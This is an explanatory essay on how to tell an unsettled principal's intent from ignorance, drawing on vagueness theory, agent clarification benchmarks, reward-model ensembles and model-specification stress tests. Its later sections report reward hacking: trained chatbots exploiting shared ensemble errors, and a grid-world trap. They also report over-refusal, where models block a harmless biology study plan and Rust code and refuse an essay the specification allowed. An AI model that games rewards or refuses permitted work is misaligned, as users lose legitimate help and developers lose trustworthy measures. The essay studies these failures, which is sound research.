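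Suppose that "happy picture" can refer to either the face or the word. A smiling face marked HAPPY is then a happy picture, but whether a smiling face marked SAD is one is undecided. The statement "half of the test images are happy pictures" is true under both readings, because the four combinations of face and word are equally common. A developer who needs only that number can report it without asking the principal which reading was meant. If "happy picture" could also mean that both the face and the word are happy, or that at least one is, the share could be a quarter, a half or three quarters. The method therefore requires deciding first which candidates are valid.

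Critics object that a sentence doesn't become true just because it would be true under every meaning someone might later give it. This objection matters less to the developer, who needs the number to be right whatever the principal decides. Critics also find it strange that supervaluationists must call "Exactly one of the two rules is the target" true, because it is true under both readings, even though it isn't true of either rule that it is the target. So people who believe in a hidden target and people who don't can both say there is exactly one target, but mean different things.

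The main rival theory is *epistemicism*, which holds that vagueness is a form of ignorance. Its best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, accepts that a person stops being a child on an exact day, but argues that nobody can know which day, because knowledge requires a margin for error. If today were someone's last day as a child, your belief that they are still a child would be right only by luck, so it wouldn't be knowledge. Many philosophers find it hard to believe in a hidden threshold. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) states the opposite view that neither our concept of baldness nor our linguistic practices specify an exact number of hairs. Epistemicists reply that people overestimate how much of a word's meaning comes from decisions, and that much of it is settled by default.

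The margin for error explains ignorance about gradual boundaries, such as how faint a smile can be. It doesn't obviously explain the mixed faces in HappyFaces, where the smile may be broad and the word legible. An epistemicist about these faces would have to claim that the principal's habits and purposes determine a rule that she can't report. If so, asking her wouldn't reveal the target, and in practice she would have to make a decision, just as if there were no target. The difference is that, on the epistemicist view, her decision could be wrong.

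The Stanford Encyclopedia also observes that speakers can settle an ambiguity by declaring which meaning they intended, but can't settle a borderline case this way. Someone who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen is departing from what the word literally means. A principal has more freedom because she has authority over her own task. She may declare that a happy picture is one with a smile, whether or not "happy" means that in English.

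### Asking as a test

Without settling the philosophical dispute, a developer can still look for differences in how principals answer. A practical test might have four steps.

1. Show the principal a mixed face and ask for a label and a reason, without mentioning any candidate rules.
2. On another day, ask about more mixed faces in a different order and with different wording.
3. Use her reason to predict her answers to less similar cases, such as a cartoon smile or the word "happy" in another language. Then show her those cases.
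4. Explain the competing rule and ask whether a system that followed it would have failed at the task.

| What the developer observes | If the intent is unidentified | If the intent is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to similar pictures | stay the same | change with order or wording |
| Answers to unfamiliar cases | follow from her reason | need a new reason each time |
| Reaction to the competing rule | says that it misses the point | finds it acceptable too, or can't say |

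A principal who is equally happy with both rules can leave the decision to the developer. A principal who can't tell whether they prefer one needs more time, or a clearer explanation of what each rule would lead to.

We can also check whether the principal becomes less confident when she hears that other people interpret the request differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that a word has a second meaning doesn't normally undermine what a speaker said. Someone who claims that all bachelors are men won't retract the claim after learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. Learning that a case is borderline, however, does reduce confidence. A principal who meant facial expressions should therefore stand by her answer when she hears that "happy pictures" could refer to the words. If she begins to doubt it, she may not have had a settled intention.

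If her answers were independent, a few of them would be strong evidence about whether she has a definite rule. Suppose a principal with a definite rule slips 5% of the time, while one without a rule chooses between the face and the word at random. If each labels ten mixed faces, the probability that all ten labels fit one rule is about 60% for the first principal and 0.2% for the second. The probability of a six-to-four split is about 0.1% for the first and 41% for the second.

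Real answers are rarely independent, however, because a principal who makes up a rule when she sees the first face may keep to it to be consistent. Evidence from before the first question, such as pictures she has already sorted or a complaint about an earlier system, is more reliable.

### Other reasons for unstable answers

Inconsistent answers don't prove that intent is unsettled either. A change in wording may have changed the question. "Is this person happy?" is about the person, while "Is this a happy picture?" might not be, so different answers to them can both be correct. People also answer inconsistently because they are tired, make careless mistakes or change their minds, and several people answering for one organisation may disagree.

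The principal's answers can vary near a gradual boundary even if her rule is exact. Suppose she counts a smile as happy if its strength is above 5 on a ten-point scale, but her impression of its strength varies with a standard deviation of one point. She will call a smile of strength 5.2 happy 58% of the time and one of strength 8 happy 99.9% of the time. If her hesitation disappears when the pictures are clearer, that suggests she had trouble seeing them, but hesitation about a broad smile behind large, clear letters needs another explanation.

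She may also have a definite goal, such as predicting people's reported moods, and change her answers because she doesn't know which rule would achieve it. The developer can ask what information would help her decide. If she names a fact, such as how often people smile when they are unhappy, her uncertainty is at least partly ordinary ignorance.

A further explanation is *contextualism*, the theory that vague words apply to different things in different circumstances. The encyclopedia's example is "weed", which includes dandelions for someone looking after a lawn but not for a farmer who grows them to sell. A principal could consistently go by the face when choosing photographs for a family album and by the word when checking printed cards. Her answers would look unstable to a developer who didn't record the purpose, even though the purpose would fully predict them.

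### How often do AI agents ask?

AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, could ask a principal these questions themselves. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ask when a request lacks important information. The paper distinguishes *underspecification*, where the agent can't complete the request without information that is missing, from *semantic ambiguity*, where the request has several valid interpretations, each of which may lead to a complete answer. It tests only underspecification, a term that has a different meaning when applied to training data.

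The team took clear tasks from three existing benchmarks, removed parts of the instructions and had agents attempt each version several times. They call a version *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails, *divergent* if some attempts succeed and the end results vary, and *benign* if every attempt succeeds because the agent can infer what is missing. They discard a version if the removal creates a different task and every attempt completes that task correctly, reaching the same wrong result for the original. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request to find all users, so the agents agree with each other but don't do what the original author wanted. The team discarded 18 of 233 candidate versions from one benchmark for this reason.

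The final collection has 285 versions. Agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the removed information. The table shows the share of attempts in which agents asked at least one question.

| Model | Tool-use tasks | Office tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
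| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Newer models have replaced these five, so the differences between them matter more than the exact figures. Asking more often isn't always better. One in five of the tool-use versions was benign, meaning that earlier agents had managed without the missing information, and GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least 85% of its attempts at these. But asking clearly helped. Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tool-use tasks without access to the user and 78% with it, counting a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

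Instructions strongly affected how often agents asked questions. Over 300 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions said the user was sitting there waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed. This gives some support to Christiano's view that recognising a gap is only part of the problem. The questions were also often poor. An AI judge faulted the quality of the questions in 97% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked something. The most common fault across the models was combining several questions in one, so a principal's "yes" may not show which part she was answering.

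Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested both ambiguous and missing information. They rewrote each of 48 tasks in six ways, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. One original task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the instruction is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the agent gets only the file's location. Five models, each running in four software frameworks, made 20,160 attempts. With complete instructions, they finished the task without breaking any of its constraints 76.5% of the time.

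| What was unclear | Success, ambiguous | Success, missing | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one. Similarly, Pu and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 Flash often made confident but wrong assumptions about vague phrases such as "the file". An agent that has found one plausible reading may not look for another, whereas a request with no goal gives it no reading to adopt. Agents almost never asked about missing constraints, which are especially hard to notice because the rest of the request still makes sense.

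The rates are much lower than in *LHAW*, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because *LHAW* gave agents a tool for asking questions, while nobody answered the agents in *AM-Bench*. The rates also depended heavily on the software framework. Agents in one framework asked in 26.6% of attempts on the unclear tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Huang and colleagues estimate how much answers would have helped by replacing each attempt that included a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals and from 25.0% to 31.6% for ambiguous ones.

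Both benchmarks assume that the principal has one target in mind. The simulated user in *LHAW* always knows the removed information, and *AM-Bench* scores every version against the original task. An agent that responds to "pick a suitable summary" with a short description of the file therefore fails, because the hidden task was to count lines. A real principal who wrote those words might have accepted either. To test agents on unsettled intent, a benchmark would need simulated principals who accept several outcomes or haven't yet decided, and it would need to credit any outcome the principal accepts.

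## What does disagreement mean in learned rewards and written rules for AI behaviour?

A task like counting the lines in a file takes one sentence to state. A company that trains a general chatbot needs a broader standard, one for good answers to any request, and usually supplies it through a learned reward, a written set of rules or both. The target that the models learn is then itself an objective. Models may disagree about it because they have learned it badly, or because the people behind it want different things or haven't decided what they want.

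Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers from which a human rater has picked the better one. The reward model scores answers by how much people would like them, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

In the standard version, if answers A and B get scores of a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1/(1 + exp(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.41 gives 60%.

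### Identical data, different rewards

In *Helping or Herding?*, an early study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes. At each size, they pretrained five language models on general text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on each task. The models were small by current standards, with at most three billion parameters. On held-out data, the 25 models in each set looked interchangeable. At the largest size, they predicted raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

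The differences appeared when the team used the reward models to choose answers or train for high scores. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers highest more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant's replies. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the one used to choose an answer scored that answer almost as highly as it did, while models with other pretraining seeds scored it much lower. Training a summariser against one reward model also made the 25 copies' rankings of its outputs less similar. This is also distribution shift, but here the training itself moves the outputs away from the answers that raters compared.

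Averaging five reward models helped, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model used for evaluation scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when the choice was based on a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five with different pretraining seeds.

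Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. In the comparison data for the assistant task, about 8% of replies were lists, among both those raters preferred and those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task and lost their numbers on another. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

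Newer models show the same instability. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. That fact is not in dispute, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

However, a spread in raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 5 and 4, both predict that 73% of raters prefer the first. Eisenstein and his co-authors point out that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change a model's predictions, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls the scores towards zero. Comparing which answer each model scores higher avoids the problem.

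Banerjee and colleagues use the spread in reward models' scores to make training more cautious. They penalise a chatbot for departing from its original behaviour, and the penalty is larger for answers with a wider spread. With the small language model GPT-2, the share of training runs that ended worse than they started fell from 29% to 5%. Treating the spread as ignorance makes sense here because the scores came from ten copies of one model.

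A second set of experiments applies the same penalty to differences of opinion. A language model simulates a diverse population and gives each text a range of scores for aesthetic value, with a wide range if people would disagree. The variance is the squared width of the range divided by 12, so a text with scores between 45 and 55 has a variance of 8.3, and one with scores between 1 and 100 has a variance of 817. The penalty on the second text is therefore about 98 times as strong, even though each person in the simulated population may be quite sure of their own taste. The experiments also define the true reward as the middle of the range, which for a sharply divided public might be a score that nobody would give.

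### Ensembles that represent different people

Other researchers want disagreement within an ensemble to reflect disagreement among people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer one answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares. If 60% of annotators prefer A, an ensemble in which six of ten models prefer A has an error of zero on that pair. A single model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.4², or 0.16.

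Pairwise calibration compares an ensemble's votes with people's votes, which can differ without anyone being wrong. The calibration that makes disagreement equal error compares the ensemble's votes with correct labels instead.

Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another. The first learns from the shares of annotators who preferred each answer. If it scores A above B where only 60% of annotators prefer A, the ensemble's share for A is 100%, which is 40 points too high. The second model trains on this gap, which pushes it towards B. After adding each model, the procedure recalculates every model's weight.

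The team built an ensemble of eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. The average share of annotators in the majority ranged from 63% to 84% across the datasets. On all four, two to four models were enough to match how annotators split on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one side, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. The models also ranked new answers differently from each other, though less so on the smallest dataset, the Reddit summaries.

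That comparison leaves out the option of using one model to represent the split as a probability. An ordinary reward model that scores A 0.41 higher than B also predicts a 60% share for A. The ensemble's advantage comes later, when training the chatbot. A chatbot trained hard on the single model would tend to give answer A every time, whereas some of the chatbots trained on the ensemble's members would give B. Also, one of the four datasets used scores from models instead of human annotators, so it doesn't test whether the method represents people.

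### One comparison with a 60/40 split

If six of ten reward models prefer answer A and four prefer answer B, that split is compatible with very different patterns of public opinion.

| What people prefer | Share who prefer A | Error of the 6–4 ensemble | Result of asking more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are divided | 60% | 0 | about 60% choose A |
| Everyone prefers A | 100% | 0.16 | nearly everyone chooses A |
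| Everyone prefers B | 0% | 0.36 | nearly everyone chooses B |

In the first row, the spread of rewards accurately reflects a divided public. In the other two, the public agrees but the models haven't learned what it wants, perhaps because the training data contained too few comparisons of this kind. An engineer who sees only the ten models can't tell which row applies.

Careless answers can look like real disagreement, even in a large survey. If everyone prefers A but raters click the wrong button 40% of the time, 60% of the labels will favour A however many people answer. Asking each person twice would expose the carelessness, because people with firm preferences would give the same answer both times, while careless raters would do so only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

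Halpern and his co-authors deliberately work without annotators' identities, so they can't use this check. They also acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same shares. An ensemble can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still represent the wrong population. For example, if 60% prefer A to B on one question and 60% prefer C to D on another, the share of people who prefer both A and C could be anything from 20% to 60%. At 20%, the majority shifts between questions, while at 60% the public is split into two fixed camps.

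When the public is divided, the target is ambiguous only if the principal hasn't decided how differences between people should count. If the principal has decided that the chatbot should reflect the range of public opinion, the 60% share is itself the target. If the principal has decided to follow the majority, A is correct. Halpern and colleagues make part of this choice explicit by listing three uses for an ensemble: showing users several views, letting them pick one, or choosing one at random in proportion to its weight. For highly contested subjects, they say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

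### Can a reward model learn the size of the disagreement?

A single reward model can also predict a spread directly. In Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, each answer has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and its reward on any occasion is a draw from the corresponding normal distribution. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

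Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The probability is 60% when the means differ by 0.36 and the standard deviations are 1, and also when the means differ by 3.6 and the standard deviations are 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change any preference probability, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the absolute size of the spread.

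Fang and colleagues prove that two extra judgements per answer are enough to fix it. Each judgement records whether the answer's reward reaches a threshold, such as 0 for "acceptable" or 1 for "good". If the model learns that an answer reaches the first threshold 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the reward's mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the first figure is 69%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In tests on four datasets with divided preferences, adding these judgements improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained on them.

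The standard deviation that the proof identifies has no single interpretation. A value of 2 could describe people with different tastes, one person whose mood changes, or a group of careless raters. In the experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so part of the learned spread may reflect how hard those models are to predict.

### When aggregation discards acceptable answers

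Comparisons force a rater to choose between two answers even if both are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking raters to accept or reject each answer separately. In their example, about the date of Malaysia's independence, a rater could accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A system that keeps only the top answer would treat the other one the same way as a false answer.

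Twenty Malaysian participants rated answers to 107 prompts about value-laden local questions. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each approved by a majority of the raters. Picking one winner per prompt made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 and 14. But each answer had majority approval on a similar number of prompts (79, 80 and 73).

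These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that a prompt can have several valid answers. The raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each rater had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have had majority support on about 80% of the prompts, almost exactly what the study found. Ties are common with three raters, and if they went to the earlier answer, random raters would also have given the first answer about 56 wins. The paper doesn't specify how ties were broken. So the counts show that the raters were generous, but they don't explain why. The raters' written reasons are better evidence, since some of them support a losing answer from a coherent local or practical point of view.

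Chua and colleagues mainly argue that a single score per answer can't show whether a losing answer was wrong or merely less popular, and this holds whatever the counts mean. They avoid claiming that every losing answer is valid.

### Is model spread ignorance and annotator spread ambiguity?

It would be convenient if the source of a disagreement revealed its kind. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, assumes that it does. The method attributes the spread among an agent's value estimates to ignorance, and the spread among human annotators to ambiguity in the objective. It then divides the average value of an action by

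1 + λ(α × model spread + β × annotator spread),

where λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With λ = 2 and both weights at 0.5, an action worth 10 drops to 3.3 if the model spread is 2 and the annotators agree. It drops to the same 3.3 if the annotator spread is 2 and the models agree.

Singha tested this in a grid world with a trap that appears rewarding but is harmful. An ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting by model spread alone cut this to 4, discounting by annotator spread alone cut it to 9, and using both brought it close to zero.

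The annotators were simulated, and their profiles undermine the label Singha gives to their disagreement. One stays close to the truth, one is partly deceived and so finds the trap mildly attractive, and one answers erratically. The trap is harmful whatever they answer, so the objective is not ambiguous. Their disagreement is a useful warning because two of the three are unreliable.

The assignment can also fail in the other direction, as with two perfect HappyFaces classifiers, one of which has learned expressions and the other words. All four combinations are possible.

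| Who disagrees | Out of ignorance or error | Because of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten copies score the same answer about Superman differently | One classifier reads faces and the other reads words |
| Annotators | One falls for a trap and another answers erratically | One dates independence to 1957 and another to 1963 |

For Singha's purpose the mistake does little harm, since the agent should avoid a doubtful reward whatever the reason for the doubt. But it would matter to a developer who used the two numbers to decide what to do next. Seeing a high annotator spread, the developer might ask the principal to clarify the objective, when the real solution might be to replace a careless annotator.

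### Stress-testing a written specification

Some developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its published *model specification*, a document of principles and examples. If models trained on the same document respond to a request in opposite ways, the document may be unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to look for weak points in OpenAI's specification.

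1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other. In one of them, a user wants a paragraph that promises a company's board a 50% saving from cloud computing, without caveats.
2. The language model wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user leans towards one value or the other. This left over 410,000 usable requests.
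3. Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered them.
4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). It did this for both values, and the team then matched every real answer to a point on each scale.
5. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions, taken for whichever value gives the larger figure.

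If five models score 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 on one value and all score 3 on the other, the disagreement is about 2.4. Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Over 70,000 of roughly 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests produced large differences across most of the models.

To relate disagreement to OpenAI's specification, the study had three language models read the full specification and judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer was flagged if at least two of the three judged it non-compliant or couldn't tell. The table is based on 1,000 requests of each kind.

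| Requests | All five answers pass | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to the argument. If the text is clear and the five answers cover a wide range, at least one should be acceptable, so when all five fail, perhaps no answer could satisfy the text. Zhang and colleagues found cases where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the principle of assuming that users have good intentions. The share of requests with all five answers flagged rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

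Disagreement therefore helps find such cases but doesn't reliably show what caused them. Even among the high-disagreement requests, 90% had at least one answer that passed, and for those the text may be clear and the other models may have broken it. The result also depends on how many evaluators must object before an answer fails. If one objection is enough, all five answers fail on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests.

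Models can also disagree when every answer is acceptable. One user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused. The evaluators accepted both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of detail in the specification, though its writers may have been content to allow either response.

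Models can also agree while breaking the rules. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells models to present views from across the range of opinion. A search for disagreement alone would miss this case, and it would also miss an ensemble in which every network relies on the words in HappyFaces.

### Three evaluators and one text

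The evaluators themselves often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 72% of the answers on average. Evaluators who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement they covered:

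(72 − 52)/(100 − 52) = 0.42.

A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance and 1 would mean perfect agreement, so 0.42 is moderate.

Differences in strictness could explain some of this, since Claude 4 Sonnet flagged about a third more answers than the others. But o3 and Gemini were almost equally strict and still gave different verdicts on 23% of the answers. Their flag rates imply that o3 objected and Gemini didn't on about 11% of the answers, and that the reverse happened on about 12%. A difference in strictness can't explain disagreement that is almost equal in both directions.

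Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disputed cases to different readings of the specification. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 found no false statement in the answer and passed it. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be accurate. Both readings are defensible, and the specification would need another sentence to make clear which one applies.

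### Is the text ambiguous, or are the models different?

The twelve models differ in much more than their random seeds, so they are not an ensemble in the usual sense. Their developers used different data, training methods and rules, so the models might disagree even about a clear text. Zhang and colleagues found several examples, including two that required no new interpretation of the rules. In one, a separate safety filter on Claude 4 Opus blocked a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology. In the other, a request for code that uses "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust, larger models refused and smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

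Looking only at OpenAI's five models removes the differences between companies, but the models still vary in size, age and training. If ambiguity in OpenAI's text were the main cause of disagreement, disagreement among these five should predict problems with the text better than disagreement among all twelve. It did predict them better, with all five answers flagged in 5.1% of cases compared with 3.6%, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

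The same objection applies to the evaluators, since they also come from three companies with different ideas of good behaviour. Their written reasons are better evidence of ambiguity than their verdicts, because a reader can check whether the text supports both interpretations. But a language model can give a plausible reason for a verdict that its training had already made likely.

A more direct test would change the text and keep the models fixed. A developer could add a sentence stating that a curriculum may omit topics at a parent's request, and have the same three evaluators judge the same answers again. If their verdicts converge, the missing sentence was at least part of the cause. If they don't, the evaluators probably differ in skill or habit. As a control, the developer could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Zhang and colleagues recommend using high-disagreement cases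 to revise specifications, and developers could run this test when they make those revisions.

Asking the specification's writers what the missing sentence should say would also help. If they know immediately, their intent was probably just unidentified, but if they have to debate whether accuracy or the parent's wishes should come first, it was unsettled.
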